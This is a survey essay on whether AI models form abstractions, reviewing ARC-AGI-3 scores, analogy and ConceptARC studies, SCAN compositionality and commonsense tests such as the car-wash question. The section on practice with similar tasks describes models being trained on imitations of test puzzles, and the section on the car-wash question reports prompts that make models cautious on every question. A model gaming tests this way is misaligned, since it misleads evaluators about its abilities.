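When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it also wrote real programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added rules for combat, and then modelled the moving guards. Another program compared the predictions with what happened. EMPA worked similarly, but it received a list of the objects and a language made for its games. Astra had to find the objects in the grid and choose how to describe them.

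This is hard to reconcile with the claim that deep learning does not acquire structured models, at least if the claim covers small artificial worlds. The network had to understand the game to write useful notes, so the structure is not only in the notes.

The notation is weaker evidence about how Astra reached 99.9 percent, because in those runs the harness preserved reasoning that ARC Prize could not see. That reasoning might have been in the same shorthand, ordinary English or something less readable. The visible notation shows that Astra can build a symbolic model, but not that its best scores depended on one.

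### Do agents need to write programs?

In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tests this directly by running four versions of an agent on the 25 public games. The first only had to describe each game's rules in text. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. The third was regularly told to simplify its program by replacing special cases with general rules. The fourth also had to check that its program reproduced every recorded move exactly, and was given templates and tools for doing so.

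These requirements correspond roughly to parts of Bayesian program induction. The simulation is the program, the pressure to simplify acts like a prior, and the check against past moves acts like a likelihood. The table gives the scores in percent. Rodionov used an updated harness for GPT-5.6 Sol and tested only two versions with it.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
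|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

Requiring the model to write a program did not reliably help, and it lowered GPT-5.5's score. Simplifying the program usually helped. The version with checks did best every time, but in the first four rows it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as the text-only version. A better model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than any of the requirements. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, the text-only version finished every level in 41 percent fewer moves than the human baseline.

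The experiment shows that a strong agent does not need to keep a complete, runnable model of the game. It doesn't show that agents can do without code, because all four versions could run Python at any time. The differences between the versions are uncertain because Rodionov ran each one only once per game and setting.

Zeng and colleagues' harness, which does require such a model, scored 95.35 percent on the same public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, slightly less than Rodionov's text-only agent. Zeng and colleagues got that score after replaying the games with low scores at a higher reasoning setting and keeping the better result.

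Marcus called Astra's use of symbols extraordinarily vindicating, and these results support part of that view. Stating hypotheses explicitly, preferring simple ones and checking them against the evidence all seem useful. The results give less support to probabilistic program induction as the remedy. The games are deterministic, so an agent rarely needs a program that makes random choices, and a description in English can often replace the program.

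### Practice on similar tasks

High scores might also come from practice on very similar puzzles, which the foundation believes happened with the first two tests. A company can have a model invent millions of grid puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that succeeded. Keeping the test puzzles secret then does little to prevent this, because the model has practised on something close to almost any puzzle it will meet.

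As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This shows that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but not that it had seen the hidden puzzles or practised on millions of imitations.

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately made its hidden games unlike the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder, but a company can also generate large numbers of unfamiliar games to practice on. Outsiders cannot tell from the scores how much of the improvement between March and September came from such practice. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 also came out after the public games, so their training data may have included material about those games. This affects Rodionov's results and those of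 Zeng and colleagues more than Astra's semi-private score.

If OpenAI did train Astra on thousands of invented games, its performance would be less impressive by Chollet's definition of intelligence. But Astra would still be a network that had learned through training how to work out the rules of a new game. This would count against the claim about deep learning almost as much as a score achieved without practice. It would count slightly less because the skill might not extend far, since practice on grid games may not help much with working in a kitchen or handling a quarrel. Scores alone also cannot show that a solver used the intended rule, so researchers built variations such as ConceptARC.

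### What it costs to solve a game

With OpenAI's memory features and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. But this measure of efficiency counts only the moves a model makes and leaves out the thousands of possible moves it can consider before each one.

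People still cost far less than Astra. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished. At the success rate on the public games, that comes to roughly $35 per finished game, about a tenth of Astra's cost. Astra's best score with the standard harness cost even more, at $26,098, presumably because the model had to work out the same things repeatedly.

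A better harness can greatly reduce the cost. NVIDIA's agents played the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol for about $13 each, close to what a person was paid for an attempt. On grid puzzles, AlexNot costs a tiny fraction of a cent, but it solves far fewer of them. The evidence that people learn better than AI from few examples therefore now lies in the computation and training behind each move, rather than in the number of moves a player needs.

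### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics provides evidence about abstraction that doesn't depend on a test designer. Before its low score on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture applies to any network of points and lines in which removing any single line leaves all connected points connected, and it states that one can choose a list of loops that together use every line exactly twice. For the edges of a cube, the outlines of the six faces work, because each edge borders two faces. The difficulty is to show that suitable loops exist in every such network, including those that are not the edges of any solid.

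Other AI results of 2026 include OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. A model cannot prove a statement about infinitely many cases by remembering similar ones. It has to abstract, which means finding structure that all the cases share. These proofs therefore rule out the idea that trained networks can only match surface patterns.

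However, mathematicians had already defined the objects and stated the question precisely, and a proof can be checked step by step. In an ARC game, the player has to work out what the objects are and what counts as winning. This difference mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could prove a famous conjecture but solved few of the games, even when it could keep its reasoning. Everyday problems are usually closer to the games in this respect, and they often have no exact test of success.

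Faisal reports that the foundation makes a similar distinction. In its view, AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test what it calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones. That boundary may be hard to draw, because a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for decades probably contains at least one new idea, even if people supplied the question.

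## Controlled variations of analogy and composition tasks

A solver can answer a puzzle correctly without using the intended rule. To check for this, researchers can keep the rule and change the puzzle's surface, for example by replacing letters with symbols. A solver that has abstracted the rule should lose little accuracy, while one that relies on similar puzzles in its training data should lose a lot. People need to take the changed test too, because the change may make the puzzle harder for everyone.

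### Shuffled alphabets

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter strings as a simple setting for studying analogy. If `a b c d` becomes `a b c e`, most people say that `i j k l` should become `i j k m`, because the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave problems like this to 57 students and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 had no training on the task but did better than the average student. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

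*Response* (2023) suggested that GPT-3 might be reciting its training data, and tested it on less familiar versions, including some with a shuffled alphabet. Here is a problem with that alphabet:

```
alphabet, letters 1 to 10:    x y l k w b f z t n
alphabet, letters 11 to 20:   j r q a h v g m u o
alphabet, letters 21 to 26:   p d i c s e

example:   q a h v  becomes  q a h m
question:  k w b f  becomes  ?
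```

In this alphabet, `m` comes two places after `v`. The letter two places after `f` is `t`, so the answer is `k w b t`. The rule is as simple as before, but the model is unlikely to have seen these sequences in its training data.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) compared people and models on analogy problems that used alphabets with up to 20 letters moved, and made-up alphabets of symbols. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed fairly constant across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75 percent of these problems, GPT-3 solved 49 percent and GPT-4 solved 45 percent.

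The difference was much smaller on harder problems. When the second string had one added complication, such as running backwards, people solved 36 percent of the problems and GPT-4 solved 27 percent. With three complications, the figures were 26 and 20 percent. The evidence that people grasp these rules more robustly therefore comes mainly from the easiest problems.

Lewis and Mitchell also varied a number puzzle. In a simple case, the rows are 6 6 6, 9 9 9 and 8 8 followed by a blank. GPT-4 solved 81 percent of these puzzles when the blank was in the bottom right-hand corner, but 48 percent when it could be anywhere. People solved 72 and 77 percent, respectively. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4's results or people's. Perhaps GPT-4 did better with the blank in the corner because filling in the last cell is like continuing a text.

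Language models of that period had similar trouble with other tasks. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed a standard assumption in each of 11 tasks. An example of such a change is doing arithmetic in base 9, where 7 + 5 is written 13. GPT-4 had some success with the changed versions but did consistently worse than on the originals.

### Analogy or counting?

In their reply, Webb and colleagues argued that the shuffled alphabet mostly tested counting. To see that `m` comes two places after `v`, a solver has to find both letters' positions in an unfamiliar list. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, it was right only 10.8 percent of the time.

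Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, found that GPT-4 solved 21.7 percent of the problems by itself but did about as well as people when it could write and run code. Without being told to count, it wrote code to convert the letters into positions, then worked out the rule from the numbers. When the researchers told the same system not to use code, it solved 22.5 percent. Reasoning step by step in words helped a little, but not enough to match people.

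This is good evidence that counting caused many of the failures, but counting doesn't explain all of them. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, and many of their simplest problems required little more. Moving the blank in a number puzzle doesn't make counting harder, and GPT-4 could correctly say where the blank was.

Some of the wrong answers were reasonable. In one problem, `x k l y w` becomes `x y l k w`, and the solver has to change `h r q a j` in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, which gives `j r q a h`. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example, and gives `h a q r j`. An earlier version of the reply, by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), reports that GPT-4 with code failed all 20 problems that involved repairing a faulty sequence, but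 16 of its answers followed another valid rule. In the published version, 38 percent of GPT-4's errors across all the problems were of this kind, compared with 39 percent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's research.

### Shuffled alphabets in 2026

By 2026, the best models could solve almost all of these problems. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 problems each in the same shuffled alphabet. They did not report giving the models a tool for running code. The table shows the percentage correct.

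| Solver | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |
| People, in Webb and colleagues' study | – | 51.5 |

A sharp fall in accuracy on shuffled alphabets is no longer a general weakness of language models, since GPT-5.4 avoided it and was not the strongest model of the year. But GLM-5.3 lost half its accuracy when the letters were two places apart, which is the kind of brittleness Lewis and Mitchell described.

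The other models did worst on particular kinds of problem. When the letters were two places apart, Kimi-K3 repaired 48 percent of the faulty sequences and Qwen3.8 only 3 percent. GPT-4 had often answered these problems with another valid rule. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer and did not examine the alternatives, so the low scores may partly reflect ambiguous questions.

### Right answers and unintended rules

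Alternative rules matter even more in ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles in the style of Chollet's. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) points out that a solver can solve one counting puzzle without a general concept of counting. ConceptARC therefore tests each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with 30 different grids.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, asked three reasoning models to state the rule as well as the answer. They then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

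In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to order the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each shape's colour, and remove the first two. This happened to fit all the examples, but the numbers were arbitrary labels, and Gemini's answer to the test grid was wrong.

The models worked either from grids written as numbers or from images, and could run Python code. People saw images. The last column's figures for people and for models given numbers are derived from Beger and colleagues' percentages.

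| Solver | Correct answers | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule | All tasks with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 27% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60% | 28% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55% | 19% | 57% |
| o3, images | 29% | 30% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 6% | 21% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 7% | 39% | 14% |
| People, images | 73% | 7% | at least 54% |

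When tasks were presented as text, o3 scored slightly higher than people but more often relied on an unintended or wrong rule. Claude found the intended rule as often as o3, although its score was 21 points lower. The scores therefore exaggerate the difference between the two models in finding the intended abstraction.

With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. When o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was wrong about half the time. It also misread the image in about half of its responses. A low score on images is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot find the abstraction, since it may have found the rule but misread the grid.

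The figure for people is a minimum because the experimenters recorded no rules for wrong answers, and the team could not classify about 19 percent of the rules people gave with correct answers. If the unclassified rules were like the rest, people gave a correct answer with the intended rule on about 67 percent of the tasks, compared with 55 percent for o3 when it received the tasks as text.

In Bayesian terms, an unintended rule that fits every example has the same likelihood as the intended one, so only the prior can separate them. Beger and colleagues' results suggest that people and these models have different priors. References to objects and shapes were more common in people's rules, while references to cells, rows and numbers were more common in the models' rules. This difference can lead to errors, because two rules that give the same answers on the examples may give different answers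 on the test. In 52 percent of the cases where o3 gave a wrong answer in text, its rule fit the examples but was not the intended one.

A stated rule may not reveal how the model found its answer. The rule and the grid agreed in more than 90 percent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, but a model could have found the answer first and then described it. When the researchers ran 48 test grids three times, each model's rule was classified the same way all three times in only about 55 percent of cases, though the overall percentages were much more stable. These percentages are for models from 2025, and later models may use different rules.

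### Leaked tests and unequal conditions

Once a test is public, models can be trained on it, so its problems may no longer be unfamiliar. Webb and colleagues checked for this by giving GPT-4 a second shuffled alphabet. With code, it did almost as well as on the first. They also tried a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended before the first problems appeared, and without code it did as badly as the newer version. These are sensible checks, but Long and colleagues used only the original alphabet, which has been public since 2023, so the newer models they tested may have been trained on it.

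Beger and colleagues found signs of a similar problem with the ARC puzzles. They replaced the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as `!` and `&`, which leaves every rule unchanged. Over two runs, GPT-5.2's average accuracy fell from 79 to 65 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2. They suggest the model had overfitted to the usual digits. This was a preliminary test of one model, and the symbols may also have been harder to process as text. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with the symbols, so its success there did not depend entirely on the digits.

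Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, avoided old puzzles by generating 1,600 new ones, each with ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of the openly available models they tested, got 63 percent of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on more than 24 percent of the puzzles. A model with an independent 63 percent chance on each grid would get all ten right only about 1 percent of the time. The best model's much higher rate suggests that it found a reliable rule for some puzzles. For many others, its rule or the way it applied the rule seems to have worked on only some of the grids. Mondorf and colleagues deliberately left out the leading companies' closed models, so this result doesn't show how the best models of late 2026 would do.

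The choice of human participants also affects the comparison. Lewis and Mitchell repeated the original letter-string experiment and got much the same scores for GPT-3, but their paid online participants did better than Webb's students on the simplest problems. On ConceptARC, the human score is 73 percent if only first attempts count. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives overall human accuracy as 91 percent, compared with 25 percent for GPT-4 in the same early study. These human scores are averages that include people's mistakes, so a model can match them without being perfect.

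Instructions and tools also affect the results. Lewis and Mitchell tried several prompts and used the one that worked best for the models, but they did not let the models reason step by step. That was a fair test of the claim about GPT-3, which had answered directly, but it shows less about what a model can do when it can reason step by step or use code. On ConceptARC, people had the advantage of seeing coloured shapes, while the models did best with rows of digits. Nobody has tested whether people given the digits would also use unintended numerical rules.

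### Jumping twice

Composition means combining familiar parts in new ways. Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately knows what "dax twice" means. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether neural networks could do the same with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump once and walk three times.

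When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80 percent of the commands, the best one got 99.8 percent of the remaining commands right. The networks did much worse when the test commands differed systematically from those in training. After training on sequences of up to 22 actions, the best network got only 21 percent of longer sequences right. Giving it the correct length of each sequence raised this to 60 percent, so stopping at the wrong point was only part of the problem.

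The test closest to "dax twice" used the verb "jump". The training data included "jump" only as a single-word command, but included other verbs both alone and in combinations such as "run twice". The network then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". Lake and Baroni wrote that networks "fail spectacularly" on tasks that require this kind of systematic skill. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that networks generalised more in later tests with new combinations of familiar words, but still did not learn the rules systematically.

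*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. The comparison with people is also uneven, because an English speaker expects a new verb to combine with "twice" as other verbs do. When a network starts with no knowledge of language and sees "jump" only alone, little in its training indicates that "jump" behaves like "run". Its failure may therefore show that it lacks the right prior rather than the ability to combine parts.

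### Practice with 100,000 grammars

Lake and Baroni later tried to supply that prior through training. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* describes a standard transformer with only 1.4 million weights, trained on 100,000 small artificial languages, each with its own randomly generated grammar. For each language, the network was given some example commands with their meanings and had to interpret new ones. Words changed meaning from one language to the next, so the network couldn't rely on memorised meanings and had to work them out from the examples, then combine them.

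People and the trained network then learned the same new language, in which each answer is a row of coloured circles. Its words included these:

```
dax = red     wif = green     lug = blue
A fep         = A A A
A blicket B   = A B A
A kiki B      = the meaning of B, then the meaning of A
```

People and the network saw only 14 example commands with their answers, not these definitions. The examples show that `kiki` applies last, so in the command `wif blicket dax kiki lug` it joins `wif blicket dax` and `lug`. The first part means green, red, green, and the second means blue. `kiki` puts the second part first, so the answer is blue, green, red, green. Someone who treats every word as the name of a colour would give five circles instead.

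The network gave systematic answers about as often as people did. When the correct answers were longer than those in the examples, it did about as well as people, getting 78 percent right compared with their 73 percent. Its best version made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer. When it didn't, it made human-like errors, partly because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such errors in its training at about the rate that people made them.

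A symbolic model with the correct grammar and human-like errors predicted people's answers about as well as the network did, so the network's similarity to people doesn't show that the brain works like the network. A model with the same grammar but only random errors did worse, which suggests that people follow rules less strictly than a perfect symbol system does.

Similar training also worked on SCAN. An ordinary transformer got 99.27 percent of the new "jump" commands wrong, while one trained with constantly changing word meanings got only 0.22 percent wrong. The second network had learned to use new words in familiar structures, but it still got every command wrong when the answer had to be longer than those in training.

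Other researchers have applied the approach beyond commands. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found that networks trained in a similar way could handle new combinations of colours and animals. Like people, they did better when related examples were grouped together than when they were mixed. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends Lake and Baroni's method to spatial transformations of grids.

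### Systematicity after the change of verdict

Lake had been a leading critic of neural networks on this point, but in 2023 he and Baroni wrote that they had "successfully" addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Their network used no added symbolic machinery, so the result shows that human-like systematic behaviour does not require it. The result does not establish whether the network learned something equivalent to symbols.

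Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that they wanted an explanation of why thought is systematic, not just an example of a systematic network. A transformer can also be unsystematic, as the 99.27 percent error rate shows. Lake and Baroni attribute systematicity to practice. They point out that children also get better at learning words and combining them, and that people need years of education to master systematic reasoning in mathematics and programming. This is plausible, although the network practised on 100,000 artificial grammars and children do not learn that way.

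As with the networks that learned the number game, the training problems came from explicit rules, so symbols still helped train the network. Lake and Baroni expect this kind of practice to work when a new language resembles the ones in training, but not when it is a different kind of language.

It is unclear whether ordinary text gives language models enough practice of this kind. Text constantly introduces new names and terms and then uses them in new sentences, which may have a similar effect. Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests in 2023 suggested that GPT-4 still had difficulty with systematicity, or at least that the question was open. GPT-5.4's results with the shuffled alphabet are encouraging, but each of those problems required only one simple change, and Long and colleagues did not test combinations.

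## Everyday situations: questions, pictures, video and ordinary work

Tests of common sense require the solver to supply everyday facts about suitcases, car washes or people running for a bus that the question leaves out. Tests that use letter strings, invented languages or grid games exclude everyday knowledge on purpose, so that no solver gains from knowing more.

### From Winograd schemas to WinoGrande

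The best-known text test is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed such pairs as a test of AI in 2012. They reasoned that word associations would be of little help because the two versions share nearly all their words, so a solver would need to know how containers work.

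In a 2016 competition, the best program got 58 percent of these questions right. Three years later, language models with extra training on similar sentences passed 90 percent. Researchers then built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 problems in the same style, and used an algorithm to remove those with associations that gave away the answer. The best model at first scored 79 percent, compared with 94 percent for people. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 87.5 percent.

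The models may have learned how containers work, or the sentences may have contained unintended clues. Davis's 2023 survey of commonsense benchmarks gives some reason to doubt the tests. He listed 139 benchmarks, 102 of them based on text, and found that many contained flawed questions and that important parts of common sense had no test. He concluded that there was no reliable way to measure how much common sense AI systems had.

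Marcus and Davis also published individual failures. In 2020 they gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person with a cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another story, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half. Models since GPT-4 have handled both stories sensibly. But a good answer now proves little, because people have quoted these examples so often that the training data may include discussions of the mistakes.

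### Walking to the car wash

A new example spread in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, since the car has to be there. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 42 of the 53 recommended walking.

A single question can't show why a model fails or succeeds. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model might answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it treats driving as the safe answer to any such question. To separate the two, they also ask about someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card. That person should walk, so a model that still answers "drive" was not reasoning about the car.

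They wrote 100 pairs of this kind, in which changing a word or two, such as "couch" to "lamp", removes the unstated constraint. If *p<sub>A</sub>* is how often a model chooses the action the constraint requires when it applies, and *p<sub>R</sub>* is how often it chooses that action when the constraint is gone, the score is

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, even though it always gets the car-wash question right. A model that responds correctly to the constraint scores 1. All ten models that Li and colleagues tested applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so the usual one-sided tests made them all look better than they were.

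The exception was the kind of constraint in the original question, where some object has to be at the destination. On average, the ten models made the right choice 73 percent of the time for these constraints and 92 to 100 percent of the time for the other kinds. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46 percent of the time on average.

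To examine what goes wrong, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking or driving. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would prefer driving at every distance. The models' preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. Making the destination a car wash only shifted their preferences towards driving across all distances. Six models began to prefer driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh always preferred driving, but only because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

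This is good evidence that these seven models did not use anything like an explicit rule that the car must be present, because distance would not matter under such a rule. The models seem to have added up considerations for walking and for driving, then answered according to the total.

However, a model can know a fact and still fail to use it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,145 questions in which a user asks for help with an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The questions include prices, times or distances that could lead a model to start calculating. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and rejected the plan 54.8 percent of the time, and eight models did so less than 30 percent of the time. Models did worse on questions that contained more numbers.

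In some answers, the model mentioned the problem and then helped with the plan anyway. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the plan. Over 90 percent of the answers were then correct. The models had the knowledge, but the wording of the original question had kept them from acting on it. The test covered only cases where the model had mentioned the problem, so the finding may not apply when a model missed it completely.

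The table shows how differently the same models did in the two studies. The human score comes from the 22 raters who checked Li and colleagues' questions. It is somewhat inflated because the researchers also used the raters' answers to decide which questions to keep.

| Solver | Heeds a constraint that applies | Applies one that is absent | Difference, before rounding | Avoids Wu and colleagues' traps |
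|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 87.6 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 84.3 | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 81.6 | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61.0 | 41.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41.0 | – |
| People | 96% | 10% | 86.7 | – |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as people in Li and colleagues' study but very badly in Wu and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues offered two possible actions, which may have prompted the models to compare them, while Wu and colleagues asked for open-ended advice. Wu and colleagues also chose questions because a strong model had failed them, so their percentages do not estimate how often models fail this way in ordinary use.

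Telling a model to think about its goal first can help, but the instruction can be much less effective inside a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 set out the situation and the task before answering the car-wash question, and its success rate rose from 0 to 85 percent over 20 trials. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when given the same kind of instruction alone, but its success rates were 0 and 30 percent when the instruction was part of two longer sets like those in commercial products.

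Some fixes also just make models more cautious. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model reliably raised the score *S*, and by only 0.04. Another prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable, left DeepSeek R1's answers almost unchanged where a constraint applied. But it made the model apply constraints that weren't there so often that *S* fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Wu and colleagues also found prompts that helped, but every question in their test contains a trap, so the improvement could partly come from models becoming more cautious on every question.

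An explicit program would fix the car-wash problem if it recorded the car's location and required the car to be at the car wash. The Model Synthesis Architecture of Wong and colleagues writes such programs on demand. But a language model generates their contents, and a model that fails to account for the car when it answers in words might leave it out of the program too. So these failures are better evidence that people use structured models than that program induction is the remedy. The models that failed also date from before September 2026, and neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

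### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study from November, tested newer models on a broader range of easy questions. It gave 18 models 544 prompts in 136 families of four. The prompts in a family test the same skill with different details. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models had no tools, such as a way to run code.

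The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try. The same models averaged 85.8 percent when Kelly and colleagues gave credit for a family of prompts only if the model answered all four of its prompts correctly on all four tries.

Gemini 4 Carbon illustrates how the scores are related. It was right on 95.6 percent of single tries, and a family requires 16 right answers. If its errors fell completely at random, the probability of 16 right answers would be

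$$0.956^{16} \approx 0.49$$

Its actual score was 80.5 percent, which is much higher because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts that it usually got wrong. On an average prompt, it had a 93.8 percent chance of being right four times out of four. If success on one prompt had no connection with success on the other three in its family, the family score would be

$$0.938^{4} \approx 0.77$$

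This is close to 80.5 percent, so a model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others in the family. Among the top 12 models, most families with any error had errors on just one prompt. A model that lacked the skill altogether should have failed the other prompts too, so it seems the models had the skill but couldn't apply it to particular pictures or wordings. Models from different companies often failed the same prompts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same prompt.

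| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right, mathematics and procedures | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

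Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of a group of earlier models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had failed it at least once, so an ordinary user should see fewer errors than these scores suggest. Most of the 18 models came out after the prompts were written, so the researchers did not choose prompts because those models had failed them.

Despite its name, the exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than GPT-6.2 Astra, because nobody has measured people's consistency on whole families of prompts. Four people tried one prompt from each family, without a calculator or other tools, and were right 90.8 percent of the time. Every model in the table scored higher on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed prompts that more than one of the four people got wrong. Someone with a 90.8 percent chance of answering each of four separate prompts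 correctly would get all four right only 68 percent of the time.

It does show that people and models find different things hard. People did worst on mathematics and language and best on vision, while the models' results were in the opposite order. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Another AI model classified the errors, and a second one from a different company produced almost the same figure.

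More reasoning did little to correct the visual errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort went from low to high, its score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on the mathematics and procedures family, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on the vision family.

So the exam measures visual perception more than common sense. A person who needs glasses may also miscount mugs and still understand what a mug is for. Only 8 percent of the errors bear more directly on common sense. In these, a model overlooked a changed detail and answered the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise. These errors resemble the car-wash failures.

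### What a picture implies

A question about a picture can also depend on something the picture doesn't show. In October 2026, the AI company Elorian and Scale AI, which produces data and tests for AI developers, released a test of this kind. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports how 25 models answered questions about 288 images and 234 short videos. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 93.1 percent for 20 people.

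Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives six of the questions. One shows a light aircraft in a hangar with several people around it and asks whether they are visitors or crew. The answer is crew, because the aircraft's access panels are open. Another shows a striped flag and asks which way the wind is blowing. The answer is towards the camera. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each got all six questions wrong on all three attempts, and they all gave the same wrong answer to each question. For the flag, they answered that the wind was blowing from right to left.

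| Subject | Example | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
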